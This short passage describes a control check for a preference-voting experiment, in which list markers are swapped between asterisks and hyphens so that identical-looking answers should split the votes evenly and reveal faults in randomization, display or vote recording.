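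The experiment can include a similar check by changing the list markers in one copy of some pairs from asterisks to hyphens. Both markers look the same once displayed, so voters see identical answers and each copy should win about half of the decisive votes. A clear lead for the altered copy would suggest a fault in the random assignment, the display or the recording of votes, which the researcher would have to fix before trusting the result for bold headings.
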